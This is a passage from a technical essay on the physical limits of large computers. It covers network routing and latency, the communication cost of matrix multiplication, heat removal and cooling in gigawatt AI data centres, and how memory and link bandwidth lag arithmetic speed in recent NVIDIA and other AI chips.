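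The network must still deliver the messages without collisions. The randomised method in *Randomized Routing on Fat-Trees* (Greenberg and Leiserson, 1986) almost always finishes in time proportional to $\lambda + \log n \log\log n$, where $n$ is the number of processors and $\lambda$ is the load on the busiest link divided by its capacity. Greenberg later proved in *The Fat-Pyramid* that a related network of area $A$ can simulate any network of that area with a slowdown proportional to $\log^2 A$.

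These slowdowns are relatively small only when the machine is enormous. For a million processors, $\log n \log\log n$ is about 86 and $\log^2 A$ is about 400, before any constant factors. The fat-tree's 86 is close to the slowdown of 100 that a solid grid suffers on random requests. The proofs give worst cases, and real networks may do much better, but the proofs alone do not show that a fat-tree of a million processors has a small slowdown.

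A fat-tree is also subject to the emulation slowdown. When its $p$ processors are packed as densely as in a solid grid, it has about $p^{2/3}$ wires at the trunk, so random requests take about $p^{1/3}$ steps. The universality result implies that no other wiring pattern of equal volume could do much better, so getting more bandwidth requires giving the wires more space.

Engineers can do this, and Leiserson counts the freedom to choose the thickness of links at each level as an advantage of the fat-tree. Data centres have a lot of unused room for wires. Suppose that optical fibres 0.25 millimetres thick fill a tenth of a cross-section through a building 100 metres wide and 10 metres high. There is space for 1.6 billion fibres, which could carry 20 million terabytes per second at 100 gigabits per second each. The 1.4 million H100s that use a gigawatt read their own memory at a combined rate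 of less than 5 million terabytes per second. The building would therefore have enough room for the fibres needed to let every chip read from any other chip's memory as fast as from its own. The obstacle is the cost and power consumption of the equipment at both ends of every fibre.

### Hiding the delay

A program can often hide latency, which extra wires do not reduce, by doing something else in the meantime. In 1990 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model of this, the bulk-synchronous parallel model. A program runs in rounds. In each round, every processor computes with data it already holds, then sends and receives a batch of messages, and then waits until all the others have finished. The time for a round is about

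$$w + gh + L$$

where $w$ is the number of steps of local computing, $h$ is the largest number of messages that any processor sends or receives, $g$ is the time per message when the whole machine communicates at once, and $L$ is the fixed cost of a round, which includes latency.

Suppose a program has a billion independent pieces of work for a million processors. Each processor takes 1,000 pieces and sends their requests together, so it incurs the delay $L$ once instead of 1,000 times. In the solid block described earlier, $L$ is about 300 steps, the distance between opposite corners, and $g$ is about 50. A processor that sends one request per round waits about 350 steps for it. If it sends 1,000, the average time per request falls to about 50 steps. With links a hundred times as wide, the average would be less than one step.

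Spare parallel work thus makes up for delay, but not for too little bandwidth. Valiant showed that on a machine with enough bandwidth, a modest amount of spare work lets programs written for the ideal machine run with only a constant-factor loss of efficiency. His method spreads data randomly across the memories, so requests rarely pile up at any one of them.

Some programs have no spare work for the processor to do while it waits for data. In these programs, each step depends on the result of the last, and that result determines where in the machine the next piece of data lies. Each step then requires a round trip across a good part of the machine, so a larger machine runs the program more slowly, unless the program can move to the data instead of fetching them.

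### Why matrix multiplication scales well

Neural networks do most of their arithmetic by multiplying matrices, which needs far less communication than random requests do. Suppose a processor holds a $b \times b$ block of each of the two input matrices and of their product. It stores $3b^2$ numbers and can do $b^3$ multiplications with them, so doubling $b$ multiplies the data by four and the work by eight. Large blocks therefore have an advantage, as they did in Foster's grid of points.

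If $p$ processors share two $n \times n$ matrices and their product equally, each block has a width of $b = n/\sqrt{p}$. The amount of communication follows from this:

1. Each processor has to do $n^3/p$ of the multiplications.
2. One set of blocks provides $b^3 = n^3/p^{3/2}$ of them, so the processor needs $\sqrt{p}$ sets in turn.
3. Each new set brings in two input blocks, or $2n^2/p$ numbers.
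4. In total, the processor receives about $2n^2/\sqrt{p}$ numbers.

No arrangement of the standard method can move much less data with the same memory. *Supercomputers as a Continuous Medium* (Karp, Jansson and colleagues, 2024) uses a lower bound of about $2n^3/\sqrt{S}$ numbers moved for the whole multiplication on a single processor with room for $S$ numbers. A processor that does $1/p$ of the work with room for $n^2/p$ numbers must therefore move about $2n^2/\sqrt{p}$ numbers.

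Each processor does about $2n^3/p$ operations, counting additions as well as multiplications. Dividing by the numbers it receives gives $n/\sqrt{p}$, which is the width of its block. The operations done for each number received therefore depend only on how much of the matrices each processor holds:

| Matrix width $n$ | Processors $p$ | Block width | Numbers received by each processor | Operations per number received |
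|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 million | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 20 million | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2 billion | 1,000 |

If the matrices stay the same size while the number of processors grows a hundredfold, the ratio of communication to arithmetic rises tenfold. If the matrices instead grow enough to keep each processor's memory full, the ratio stays the same, though the larger job takes ten times as long.

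The traffic also suits a flat grid. In the simplest methods, each block moves only to the neighbouring processor after each round, and every link carries the same load whatever the grid's size. Stout notes that commercial neural-network chips use flat methods of this type, called systolic, in which numbers move between neighbouring processors in a steady rhythm.

Other algorithms fall between matrix multiplication and random requests. An ideal machine with a million processors could sort a million items in about 20 steps, the logarithm of a million, but a flat grid needs about 1,000 and a solid one about 100. The table compares the slowdown for a million processors, ignoring constant factors:

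| Job | Slowdown in a plane | Slowdown in a solid |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks | None | None |
| Multiplying matrices that grow with the machine | Does not grow with the number of processors | Does not grow with the number of processors |
| Sorting | 50 | 5 |
| A random request at every step | 1,000 | 100 |

Fisher's bound also does not limit a collection of independent tasks, such as copies of a model running for separate users, because it applies to each task separately. Training a neural network combines matrix multiplication with a regular exchange of results among all the chips, so the delay matters only relative to the length of each training round.

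### A supercomputer as a continuous medium

Karp and colleagues, who treat a supercomputer as a continuous medium, combine arithmetic, memory and distance in one formula. If a job uses a volume $v$ of the medium, its running time is

$$\frac{Q}{\beta v} + \frac{W}{\pi v} + \frac{D}{c}$$

where $Q$ is the amount of data the job moves from external memory, $W$ is the number of operations, $\beta$ and $\pi$ are the bandwidth and arithmetic speed per unit of volume, and $D$ is the distance that messages have to travel. The first two terms shrink as the job uses more of the machine, and the last one grows. For each job, a computer program searches for the volume that gives the shortest time, which is sometimes only part of the machine.

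Up to a point, doubling the size of a machine in the model can more than double its speed, because a larger volume has more local memory and the job moves less data from outside. Bilardi and Preparata (1995), in *Lower bounds to processor-time tradeoffs under bounded-speed message propagation*, had reached a similar conclusion from the limit on signal speed. A single processor with a large memory has to fetch data from far away, while many processors can each be placed next to the memory they use, so $p$ processors can be more than $p$ times as fast as one.

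In their central calculation, Karp and colleagues compare a flat machine with the density of NVIDIA's A100 chip, as if the chips lay edge to edge, with a machine a billion times as dense. Signals move at the speed of light in both. For the conjugate gradient method and the fast Fourier transform, each on a problem of a trillion numbers, the denser machine is only about 1,000 times as fast at best.

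On a flat machine of area $A$, arithmetic takes $W/(\pi A)$ and a signal takes about $\sqrt{A}/c$ to cross. The total time is smallest when the two are similar, which happens when $A^{3/2}$ is about $Wc/\pi$. The best possible time is then proportional to $1/\pi^{1/3}$, the same exponent as in Fisher's bound for a plane, so a machine a billion times denser is at most about 1,000 times faster. It would also do best with a millionth of the area, because making it larger would add more delay than it saved in arithmetic.

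The model is less convincing for existing supercomputers. Karp and colleagues convert the measured network delay of about 1 microsecond into a signal speed of 1 million metres per second, or one metre per microsecond, which is 1/300 of the speed of light. At that speed, a message would take about 19 microseconds to cross Frontier, an American supercomputer that they model as covering 370 square metres, or about 19 metres across. In a real network, most of the delay comes from the switches and the equipment at each end, and does not grow in proportion to distance.

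They compare the model with a benchmark based on the conjugate gradient method. The model predicts that Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, will be 18% faster than Frontier. The measured difference is 14%, but both predicted speeds are more than four times too high. Fugaku is faster because of its memory bandwidth and cache, so the agreement does not test how the model treats distance.

In the model, matrix multiplication is the only one of the three jobs that keeps improving as machines get denser, partly because of a generous assumption that each number in the product needs data from only $1/n$ of the machine, in its own neighbourhood. Stout repeats W. M. Gentleman's 1978 argument against this assumption. Every number in the first matrix has to combine its effect with that of every number in the second, somewhere in the product. However the numbers are laid out, some of those pairs start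 far apart, so the multiplication takes at least about as long as a signal needs to cross half the machine.

Matrix multiplication still has a large advantage because it does so much arithmetic for each crossing of the machine. Multiplying two matrices a million numbers wide takes $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations. On 10,000 square metres of the A100-like medium, the arithmetic would take about 5.6 milliseconds, while light would cross the machine in 0.33 microseconds. Leaving memory aside, the hardware would have to become about 17,000 times as dense before one crossing took as long as the arithmetic.

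## How working data centres remove their heat

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so a site that draws a gigawatt has to release about a gigawatt of heat into its surroundings. In the newest AI sites, coolant runs through plates on the chips and passes this heat to a second loop of water that serves the whole building. Outdoor machinery then releases it into the air.

### From the chip to the open air

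The heat is most concentrated at the chip. NVIDIA's Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, has two pieces of silicon of about 800 square millimetres each, according to The Economist's *How to build more powerful chips without frying the data centre* (2024), in a reprint hosted by Intel. *2.3 Power and Cooling Requirements*, an exam study guide, lists the chip's power as about 1,000 watts. It therefore gives off about 63 watts per square centimetre, roughly eight times as much as an electric hob at full power. The older H100 gave off more, 86 watts per square centimetre, because all of its 700 watts came from one piece of silicon.

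Rubin probably gives off more heat per square centimetre than either. A Rubin rack rated at 227 kilowatts draws 3.2 kilowatts for each of its 72 GPUs. If two-thirds of that goes into the GPU itself, and the GPU has as much silicon as Blackwell, each square centimetre of silicon gives off about 130 watts.

The liquid that takes up this heat is three parts water to one part propylene glycol, a kind of antifreeze. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* says it enters the plate at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. NVIDIA's guide to building such sites, the *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, specifies at least 1.5 litres per minute for each kilowatt. A kilowatt warms that flow by about 10°C, which is consistent with the temperatures above. At this rate, a 227-kilowatt rack needs 340 litres per minute, which a pipe 6 centimetres wide could carry at 2 metres per second.

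A coolant distribution unit transfers heat from the rack's coolant to the building's water without mixing the two liquids. Converge Digest reports that one model, made by DCX, can transfer 8.15 megawatts at a flow of 550 cubic metres per hour. One unit could therefore serve about 35 Rubin racks.

Outdoors, operators can cool the water with a cooling tower or a dry cooler. A cooling tower lets some of the water evaporate, which cools the rest. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans that blow outside air across finned tubes, and uses up no water. If the air is too warm for either, operators also need a chiller, which is a large refrigerator.

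Air carries much less heat than the same volume of water, so the outdoor equipment takes up the most room. A cubic metre of air that warms by 10 degrees absorbs 12 kilojoules. Removing a gigawatt of heat therefore takes 83,000 cubic metres of air per second, compared with 24 cubic metres of water. If the air moves at 3 metres per second, the dry coolers need 28,000 square metres of openings, about the area of four football pitches. A gigawatt site covers a few square kilometres, so it has room for them.

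The chip and its plate are closest to their limit because all the heat has to cross a few square centimetres there. The temperature difference between silicon and coolant is proportional to the heat flux, the heat crossing each unit of area per second. If the silicon has to stay below about 90°C and the coolant arrives at 45°C, that difference can be at most about 45 degrees. Coolant at 20°C would allow about one and a half times the heat flux, so NVIDIA's choice of warm coolant suggests that present chips still have some margin.

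This limit applies to each chip separately, and it does not tighten as a cluster grows because every added chip brings its own plate. Stacking processors on top of one another does tighten it, because the inner layers are then as hard to cool as those of stacked memory. The Economist's article describes a partial remedy, which is to place the hottest layers at the top of the stack and cooler parts, such as memory, underneath.

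### Why AI racks moved from air to liquid

Rack power has risen more than tenfold since AI companies began to fill ordinary data centres with GPUs. A rack of standard servers draws 5 to 15 kilowatts, and a rack of the eight-GPU servers that NVIDIA sold in 2022 draws 20 to 40, according to *1,000 homes of power in a filing cabinet* (Long, 2025, Goldman Sachs). The latest Blackwell racks draw 130 to 150 kilowatts, according to Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA and Partners Define a Repeatable Blueprint for AI Factory Data Centers*.

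Manufacturers publish different power ratings for Vera Rubin, the rack that NVIDIA now ships. NVIDIA's guide to managing power and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* both give 227 kilowatts, GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* gives up to 240, and NVIDIA's facilities guide gives 330. These ratings are for sizing pipes and cables, and NVIDIA warns that they do not predict what a rack will draw in use. The average draw is probably much lower, because NVIDIA expects 100 megawatts to support 40,000 Rubin GPUs with its power-management software, or 180 kilowatts for every 72 GPUs, including their share of the rest of the site.

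The planned successor, Rubin Ultra, would draw up to 600 kilowatts in a new rack named Kyber, as NVIDIA's chief executive confirmed (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*). The rack has reportedly been delayed to 2028, which the analyst firm SemiAnalysis blames on the large circuit board that connects its parts (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*).

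A cubic metre of water carries about 3,500 times as much heat per degree as a cubic metre of air. The table shows the airflow each rack would need if air removed all the heat, and the coolant flow it needs with liquid cooling. It assumes that the air warms by 15 degrees and passes through the whole 1.2-square-metre front of the rack, and that coolant flows at NVIDIA's rate of 1.5 litres per minute per kilowatt.

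| Rack | Power | Speed of the air | Flow of coolant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | 10 kW | 0.5 m/s | 15 litres/min |
| Eight-GPU servers, 2022 | 40 kW | 1.9 m/s | 60 litres/min |
| Blackwell, 2024 | 120 kW | 5.6 m/s | 180 litres/min |
| Latest Blackwell, 2025 | 140 kW | 6.5 m/s | 210 litres/min |
| Vera Rubin, 2026 | 227 kW | 10.5 m/s | 340 litres/min |
| Rubin Ultra, planned | 600 kW | 28 m/s | 900 litres/min |

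Real air speeds would be higher because the equipment blocks most of the opening. Fan power grows roughly as the cube of the airflow through a given opening. Going from 40 to 227 kilowatts multiplies the heat by 5.7 and the fan power by about 180. Fans that used 3% of the smaller rack's power would therefore use about as much electricity in the larger rack as all of its chips.

Air can still cool powerful chips if the rack holds fewer of them. *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and Future Outlook* (2025), a slide deck from the Czech supplier M Computers, lists an air-cooled machine with eight of the latest Blackwell GPUs that draws about 14.5 kilowatts and is 44 centimetres tall. Four of these machines would fill most of a rack and produce about 58 kilowatts of heat. The 72-GPU version sends 90% of its heat into liquid and 10% into air, but that 10% is still about as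 much heat as a whole rack of ordinary servers produces.

Vera Rubin racks are cooled by liquid and have no fans. NVIDIA says a server that used to take up six slots in a rack now fits in two, because it no longer needs the tall metal fins that shed heat into moving air. Liquid cooling therefore lets designers pack chips more closely, which matters because the fastest links work only over short distances.

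### How much electricity and water cooling uses

Cooling used to take up to 40% of a data centre's electricity, according to NVIDIA. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power of a site divided by the power that reaches its computers. If cooling takes 40%, PUE is at least 1.67. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) normally assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. At those values, cooling and electrical losses together would take 17% or 29% of the power.

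Warm coolant is the main reason for the improvement NVIDIA claims. Heat flows unaided only from a warmer place to a cooler one. On a 35°C day, water at 55°C loses heat to the air with only fans and pumps running. If the servers needed water at 20°C, a chiller would have to move heat from the cooler water to the warmer air. The thermodynamic minimum electricity for this is 5% of the heat moved, and real chillers use several times as much. TechRadar notes that IBM had cooled a prototype supercomputer in Zurich with 60°C liquid 16 years earlier.

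How often a site can do without chillers depends on its climate. NVIDIA expects a site in Ireland to need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year. A site in Arizona may need it for much of the year, with chillers during the worst heat. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* is more optimistic, and suggests that chillers in warmer climates may run on just a few days a year. The example site in NVIDIA's facilities guide includes chillers.

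Cooling towers need less electricity in hot weather but use a lot of water. NVIDIA puts their water use at 2.6 million US gallons per megawatt per year, or 27,000 litres a day. The figure is plausible, because evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so a megawatt of heat would evaporate 36,000 litres a day if it all left that way. A gigawatt site with cooling towers would use about 2.6 billion gallons a year. All US data centres used 17.4 billion gallons directly in 2023, according to Epoch AI, while US farms used about 2,000 times as much. Data centres can therefore have a large effect on a dry region's water supply even though their national share is small.

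Dry coolers bring this use close to zero. NVIDIA says they would save 54 million litres a day at a 2-gigawatt deployment, which is the cooling-tower figure multiplied by 2,000 megawatts. TechRadar's *Nvidia reveals its mega DSX POD modular 'AI factory'* notes that nobody has independently verified the projected savings in real operation, and that extreme heat may reduce them.

### The largest sites in 2026

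As of November 2026, Epoch AI ranks the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest AI data centre in operation, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. xAI's Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene about 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of such figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

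These data centres produce too much heat to blow it out through their walls, so their cooling equipment stands outside, where satellites can photograph it. When Epoch AI does not know how many chips a site has, it sometimes infers the computing power from the visible coolers.

Several sites are due to grow much larger. Microsoft's Wisconsin site should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028 and New Carlisle about 1,925. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

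Abilene's 824 megawatts over 875 acres come to about 230 watts per square metre, roughly what sunlight delivers to land in Texas, averaged over day and night. The site's total heat output is higher because it began with its own gas-fired power plant, and a plant that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity releases the other 60% as heat. NVIDIA's example site is denser, with 263 megawatts of computing and mechanical equipment on 157 acres, or about 410 watts per square metre. At that density, a gigawatt needs 2.4 square kilometres.

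The wind has to carry this heat away. Like the coolant in Hanson's flat city, the wind enters from the side, so a wider site has more heat to remove for each metre of its edge. If a 3-metre-per-second wind crosses a square site with a gigawatt of load and mixes the heat through the lowest 100 metres of air, the air leaves about 1.8 degrees warmer than it arrived. On a 35°C afternoon, dry coolers with 45°C coolant depend on a 10-degree difference, and this warming removes nearly a fifth of it.

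A 100-gigawatt site at the same density would be 15 kilometres wide and, on the same assumptions, would warm the air by 18 degrees. Warm air rises, so the heated layer would deepen and the actual warming would be smaller, but the operator would still have to leave more space between buildings. The largest sites now planned are forty times smaller, and the warming would reduce their efficiency modestly on hot, still days.

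### What delays larger sites

Most accounts of what delays data centre construction list electricity first. Epoch AI finds that the supply of power largely determines where companies build, and that most other features of a location matter much less. In the United States, companies favour states such as Texas, which have plenty of natural gas and fewer regulatory obstacles. Developers in Abilene, Texas, built their own gas plant so that they could start before connecting to the grid. A data centre can also obtain power that the utility could not otherwise promise by agreeing to cut its use sharply during the 1 to 5% of the time when demand peaks.

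Equipment and labour also cause delays. NVIDIA advises developers to plan early for substation parts that take a long time to arrive. It says that installing the computers, cables and pipes takes six months even at a prepared site, and blames component delays and error-prone on-site work. It offers factory-built containers that would cut this to as little as 14 days, with deliveries from early 2027. This excludes the time needed to bring power and cooling to the site.

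Heat appears in these accounts mostly as a reason why old buildings no longer work. Long expects 600-kilowatt racks to end the refitting of existing data centres, and says a specialised one takes 18 to 24 months to build. ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling, lists heavier racks, reinforced floors and better leak detection among the changes that AI equipment requires. TechPlugged's *Vertiv plugs into NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin DSX AI factory blueprint* instead describes the difficulty as bringing enough reliable power, cooling and controls into service, but Vertiv, the supplier, sells all of these.

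Most of this testimony comes from companies with something to sell, and operators rarely publish the reasons for their delays. But the testimony fits the physics, since New Carlisle already has enough cooling equipment for a gigawatt, while a gigawatt of new electricity can require a power plant.

Cooling limits computing indirectly by using scarce power. A site limited to one gigawatt of grid power can run 714 megawatts of computers at a PUE of 1.4 and 833 megawatts at 1.2, or 17% more. NVIDIA makes the same argument for 45°C coolant, since a site's power allocation is largely fixed.

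### Data centres in orbit

In space there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a computer can lose heat only by radiating it. A perfect radiator at absolute temperature $T$ gives off $\sigma T^4$ watts from each square metre of surface, where $\sigma$ is $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$. At 300 K, or 27°C, this is 459 watts. A flat panel that radiates from both faces loses 919 watts for each square metre of panel, so the area needed for a gigawatt is

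$$\frac{10^9}{2 \times 459} \approx 1.09 \text{ million square metres}$$

or a square just over a kilometre on each side. Real surfaces radiate about 90% as well, which raises the area to 1.2 square kilometres, and a panel in low orbit also absorbs heat from the Earth. Warmer coolant helps, because radiation grows as the fourth power of temperature. At an average of 50°C, which matches NVIDIA's coolant, a perfect two-sided panel would need 0.81 square kilometres.

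Adding panels behind the first would help as little as adding fins or folds, so the radiator has to be a sheet whose width grows as the square root of the power. A 100-gigawatt machine at 300 K would need a sheet more than 10 kilometres wide, with coolant pumped along it.

MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC* describes a version of the Vera Rubin rack that NVIDIA redesigned with SpaceX for use in orbit. It has 72 Rubin GPUs, and the companies plan to launch it in 2027. If it drew 227 kilowatts, as it may on the ground, it would need about 180 square metres of two-sided radiator at 50°C. That is large for spaceflight, as the International Space Station's main cooling system can remove about 70 kilowatts. Planet Labs, the first customer in the announcement, wants to use the system to spot wildfires, which needs far less than a gigawatt.

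The solar panels of such a machine would be larger than its radiators. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries 1,361 watts per square metre, so panels that convert a quarter of it would need to cover 2.9 square kilometres to supply a gigawatt. Their combined weight is a more serious objection than their area. At 5 kilograms per square metre, a radiator at 300 K would alone weigh about 5,400 tonnes, or 54 launches of 100 tonnes each. Technicians also could not easily replace a failed chip.

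An operator could avoid the giant sheet by launching many small satellites, each with its own radiator. A gigawatt would take about 4,400 satellites carrying one Vera Rubin rack each. The surface limit would then no longer matter, but any job that needed more than 72 GPUs would have to send data between satellites.

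## How bandwidth falls with distance in working AI hardware

A Rubin GPU can read its own memory about 40 times as fast as it can exchange data with GPUs in other racks. The table lists its bandwidth at increasing distances, from the arithmetic circuits to the far side of the building. Dividing each bandwidth by the GPU's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic gives the bytes available for every 1,000 FLOPs. The top speed is 17.5 million billion operations per second for Rubin and about 5 million billion for Blackwell, the older GPU in the second row.

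| Where the data comes from | Distance | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Bytes per 1,000 FLOPs | Least possible delay | Energy per bit (picojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wires at the arithmetic circuits | under 1 mm | 17,500 | 1,000 | under 0.01 ns | under 0.6 |
| The other half of the chip (Blackwell) | a few mm | 10 | 2 | about 0.02 ns | – |
| Stacked memory | about 1 cm | 19.2 | 1.1 | 0.05 ns | about 5 |
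| Another GPU in the rack | up to 2 m | 3 | 0.17 | 10 ns | – |
| A GPU across the building | 300 m | 0.45 | 0.026 | 1,500 ns | about 20 |

The bandwidths for memory, rack and building come from NVIDIA's product page, which counts both directions of the links between GPUs. The figure for the arithmetic circuits is an estimate based on one byte per operation, since a circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a running total takes in two bytes and does two operations. Rubin, like Blackwell, consists of two pieces of silicon, or dies. Blackwell's dies exchange 10 terabytes per second, but NVIDIA's description of the Rubin architecture doesn't give the speed of the link between Rubin's dies.

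The product page lists no energy figures, so the ones for the chip and its memory are estimates that Ho and colleagues collected. The 20-picojoule figure is typical of plug-in modules that convert electrical signals to light and back.

The delays in the table are how long a signal would take to travel through optical fibre, but real links take much longer. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) gives a delay of 2 microseconds between two giant Cerebras chips in the same rack. A signal could cover that distance in about 10 nanoseconds, so switches and other equipment probably cause more than 99% of the delay.

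A GPU receives data at only half of the two-way bandwidth. To run at peak speed, it has to do about 12,000 8-bit operations for each byte it receives from its own rack and 78,000 for each byte from another rack. Multiplying large matrices can meet this condition, because the number of operations per number received equals the width of the block that each processor holds. Blocks 78,000 numbers wide would be enough. Three of them take up 18 gigabytes at one byte per number, a sixteenth of Rubin's memory. A centralised algorithm that needed one byte from another rack for every 100 operations would run at about 0.13% of the chip's peak speed.

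### Edges and faces

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned plate onto a silicon wafer. One exposure covers at most a little over 800 square millimetres, which limits the size of an ordinary die. A larger processor has to combine several dies. Nvidia's Rubin has two, each around 800 square millimetres, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026).

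A chip's arithmetic capacity grows with its area, while its connections to neighbouring parts grow only with the length of its edge. The same limit applies when dies are joined. Two square dies side by side have twice the arithmetic capacity of one but only one and a half times the outer edge, because the sides that meet no longer face outward.

GPU designers already use most of a chip's edge. Each Blackwell die has four stacks of memory along its sides. On Rubin, according to SemiAnalysis, the circuits for the link to the CPU are at one end of the package and those for the links to other GPUs are at the opposite end. *Scaling the Memory Wall*, Soatto's article for the investment firm Lux Capital, calls this edge the chip's "shoreline" and explains that its length limits how much memory a GPU can have.

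NVIDIA planned a four-die package for Rubin Ultra but reportedly cancelled it in favour of one with two dies. HWCooling attributes the change to technical issues, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* attributes it to manufacturing complexity. The difficulty of assembly may therefore have limited the package's size before the shortage of edge did.

Connections through the face of a die avoid the edge problem, since the face's area grows as fast as the die's arithmetic capacity. Stacking dies allows about 10,000 connections per square millimetre, compared with 25 for dies side by side, and uses less than 1% of the energy per bit. However, a processor's heat also has to leave through its face. Designers have so far stacked memory chips on one another and mostly put the stack beside the processor.

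### The memory wall

The gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth has been widening for decades. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) fitted trends to server hardware and found that over 20 years peak arithmetic speed rose about 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth about 100-fold and chip-to-chip bandwidth about 30-fold. William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" for this problem in 1995. If a fifth of a program's data must come from main memory, and each piece takes more than five clock cycles to arrive, faster arithmetic no longer makes the program faster.

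Gholami and colleagues also measured the effect by running two early language models of similar size on an Intel processor. BERT-Base processes a whole passage at once, while GPT-2 generates one token at a time. The two did about the same amount of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer because it had to fetch far more data from memory.

Geometry alone would produce a gap of this kind. If transistors and connections shrink at the same rate until $x$ times as many transistors fit across a chip of fixed size, its area holds $x^2$ times as many circuits, but its edge holds only $x$ times as many connections. By this rule, a 60,000-fold rise in arithmetic would come with a 245-fold rise in bandwidth. Memory and link bandwidth both grew by less than that, so geometry cannot be the only cause. According to Gholami and colleagues, another cause is that designers of AI chips put peak arithmetic first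 and often simplified the memory system to make room for it.

Recent hardware has changed the trend. The table gives growth per two years, and its figures for NVIDIA's A100 (2020), B200 (Blackwell, 2024) and Rubin (2026) are calculated from several sources. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 16-bit arithmetic speed grew about sevenfold from the A100 to the B200, while memory bandwidth grew about fourfold. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* lists the speeds of NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs.

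| Hardware | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Links between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers over 20 years (Gholami and colleagues) | 3.0× | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| A100 to B200, 16-bit | 2.6× | 2.0× | 1.7× |
| B200 to Rubin, 16-bit | 1.8× | 2.4× | 1.7× |
| B200 to Rubin, 4-bit | 3.5× | 2.4× | 1.7× |

Rubin's memory bandwidth grew faster than its 16-bit arithmetic speed, reversing the long trend for one generation. But its speed in 4-bit arithmetic, which NVIDIA now promotes for training, grew faster than its bandwidth. The 4-bit comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because the same link can deliver four times as many 4-bit numbers as 16-bit ones. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) still concludes that memory bandwidth improves more slowly than arithmetic speed.

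Over the ten years from NVIDIA's P100 to Rubin, 16-bit arithmetic throughput grew about 190-fold, memory bandwidth about 26-fold and NVLink bandwidth about 19-fold. The edge rule, which considers only geometry, predicts about 14-fold growth in bandwidth. Bandwidth grew slightly faster than that, but arithmetic throughput still outgrew NVLink bandwidth by a factor of ten.

The ratio is also partly a design choice. Google makes two versions of its eighth-generation AI chip, the TPU. Based on the figures in Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, the training version can read 0.52 bytes from memory for every 1,000 4-bit operations, while the version for running models can read 0.85. Google gave the second version less computing power and more memory bandwidth because generating answers one token at a time needs more data per operation.

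### How engineers get more bandwidth

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the usual form of stacked memory, is a stack of up to about a dozen memory chips. It sits within millimetres of the processor, close enough for a very wide connection. The first version, in 2013, sent 1 gigabit per second through each of 1,024 data pins, or 128 gigabytes per second per stack. The current standard, HBM4, allows 8 gigabits per second through each of 2,048 pins, or 2 terabytes per second. Bandwidth per stack has grown 16-fold in 13 years.

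Engineers can raise a stack's bandwidth by adding pins, which takes up space, or by sending signals through each pin faster, which makes them harder to read at the other end. NVIDIA asked memory makers for pin speeds well above the standard. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) reports that in September 2026 NVIDIA cut Rubin's listed memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second, and its NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 to 3, without explanation. Hardwareluxx attributes the NVLink cut to poor signal quality at the planned 56 gigahertz, which reportedly led NVIDIA to lower the frequency to 47. AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in GPUs, used more stacks instead. Its MI455X has 12 to Rubin's 8, and is rated at 23.3 terabytes per second with pins that run slightly below the standard speed.

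Another approach is to put the memory on the processor die itself as SRAM, a fast memory built from the same kind of transistors as the arithmetic circuits. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that chips from the company Groq get about 80 terabytes per second from a few hundred megabytes of SRAM, four times the bandwidth of Rubin's HBM. But Soatto estimates that a gigabyte of SRAM covers 400 square millimetres of silicon, so Rubin's 288 gigabytes would fill about 144 full-sized dies. Because SRAM takes up so much area, even a model of 70 billion parameters needs hundreds of Groq chips.

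Cerebras makes a single chip from the largest square that fits on a standard 30-centimetre wafer. The chip is 21 centimetres wide and has as much silicon as 56 of Rubin's dies. Wires cross the borders between areas printed by separate exposures, so data can pass between them without leaving the silicon. Memory is spread across the chip, next to the circuits that use it, so its bandwidth grows with the chip's area rather than the length of its edge. That bandwidth reaches petabytes (thousands of terabytes) per second, at least 50 times Rubin's.

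A Cerebras wafer holds only 44 gigabytes, so a model of 120 billion parameters, which needs 60 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, has to spread over at least two wafers. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* repeats Cerebras's claim that its latest machine generates more than 4,400 tokens per second for one user with a model of this size. That leaves about 230 microseconds per token, so a few crossings between wafers at 2 microseconds each add little delay. A job that crossed hundreds of times per token would gain much less from the wafers' speed.

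### Larger scale-up domains
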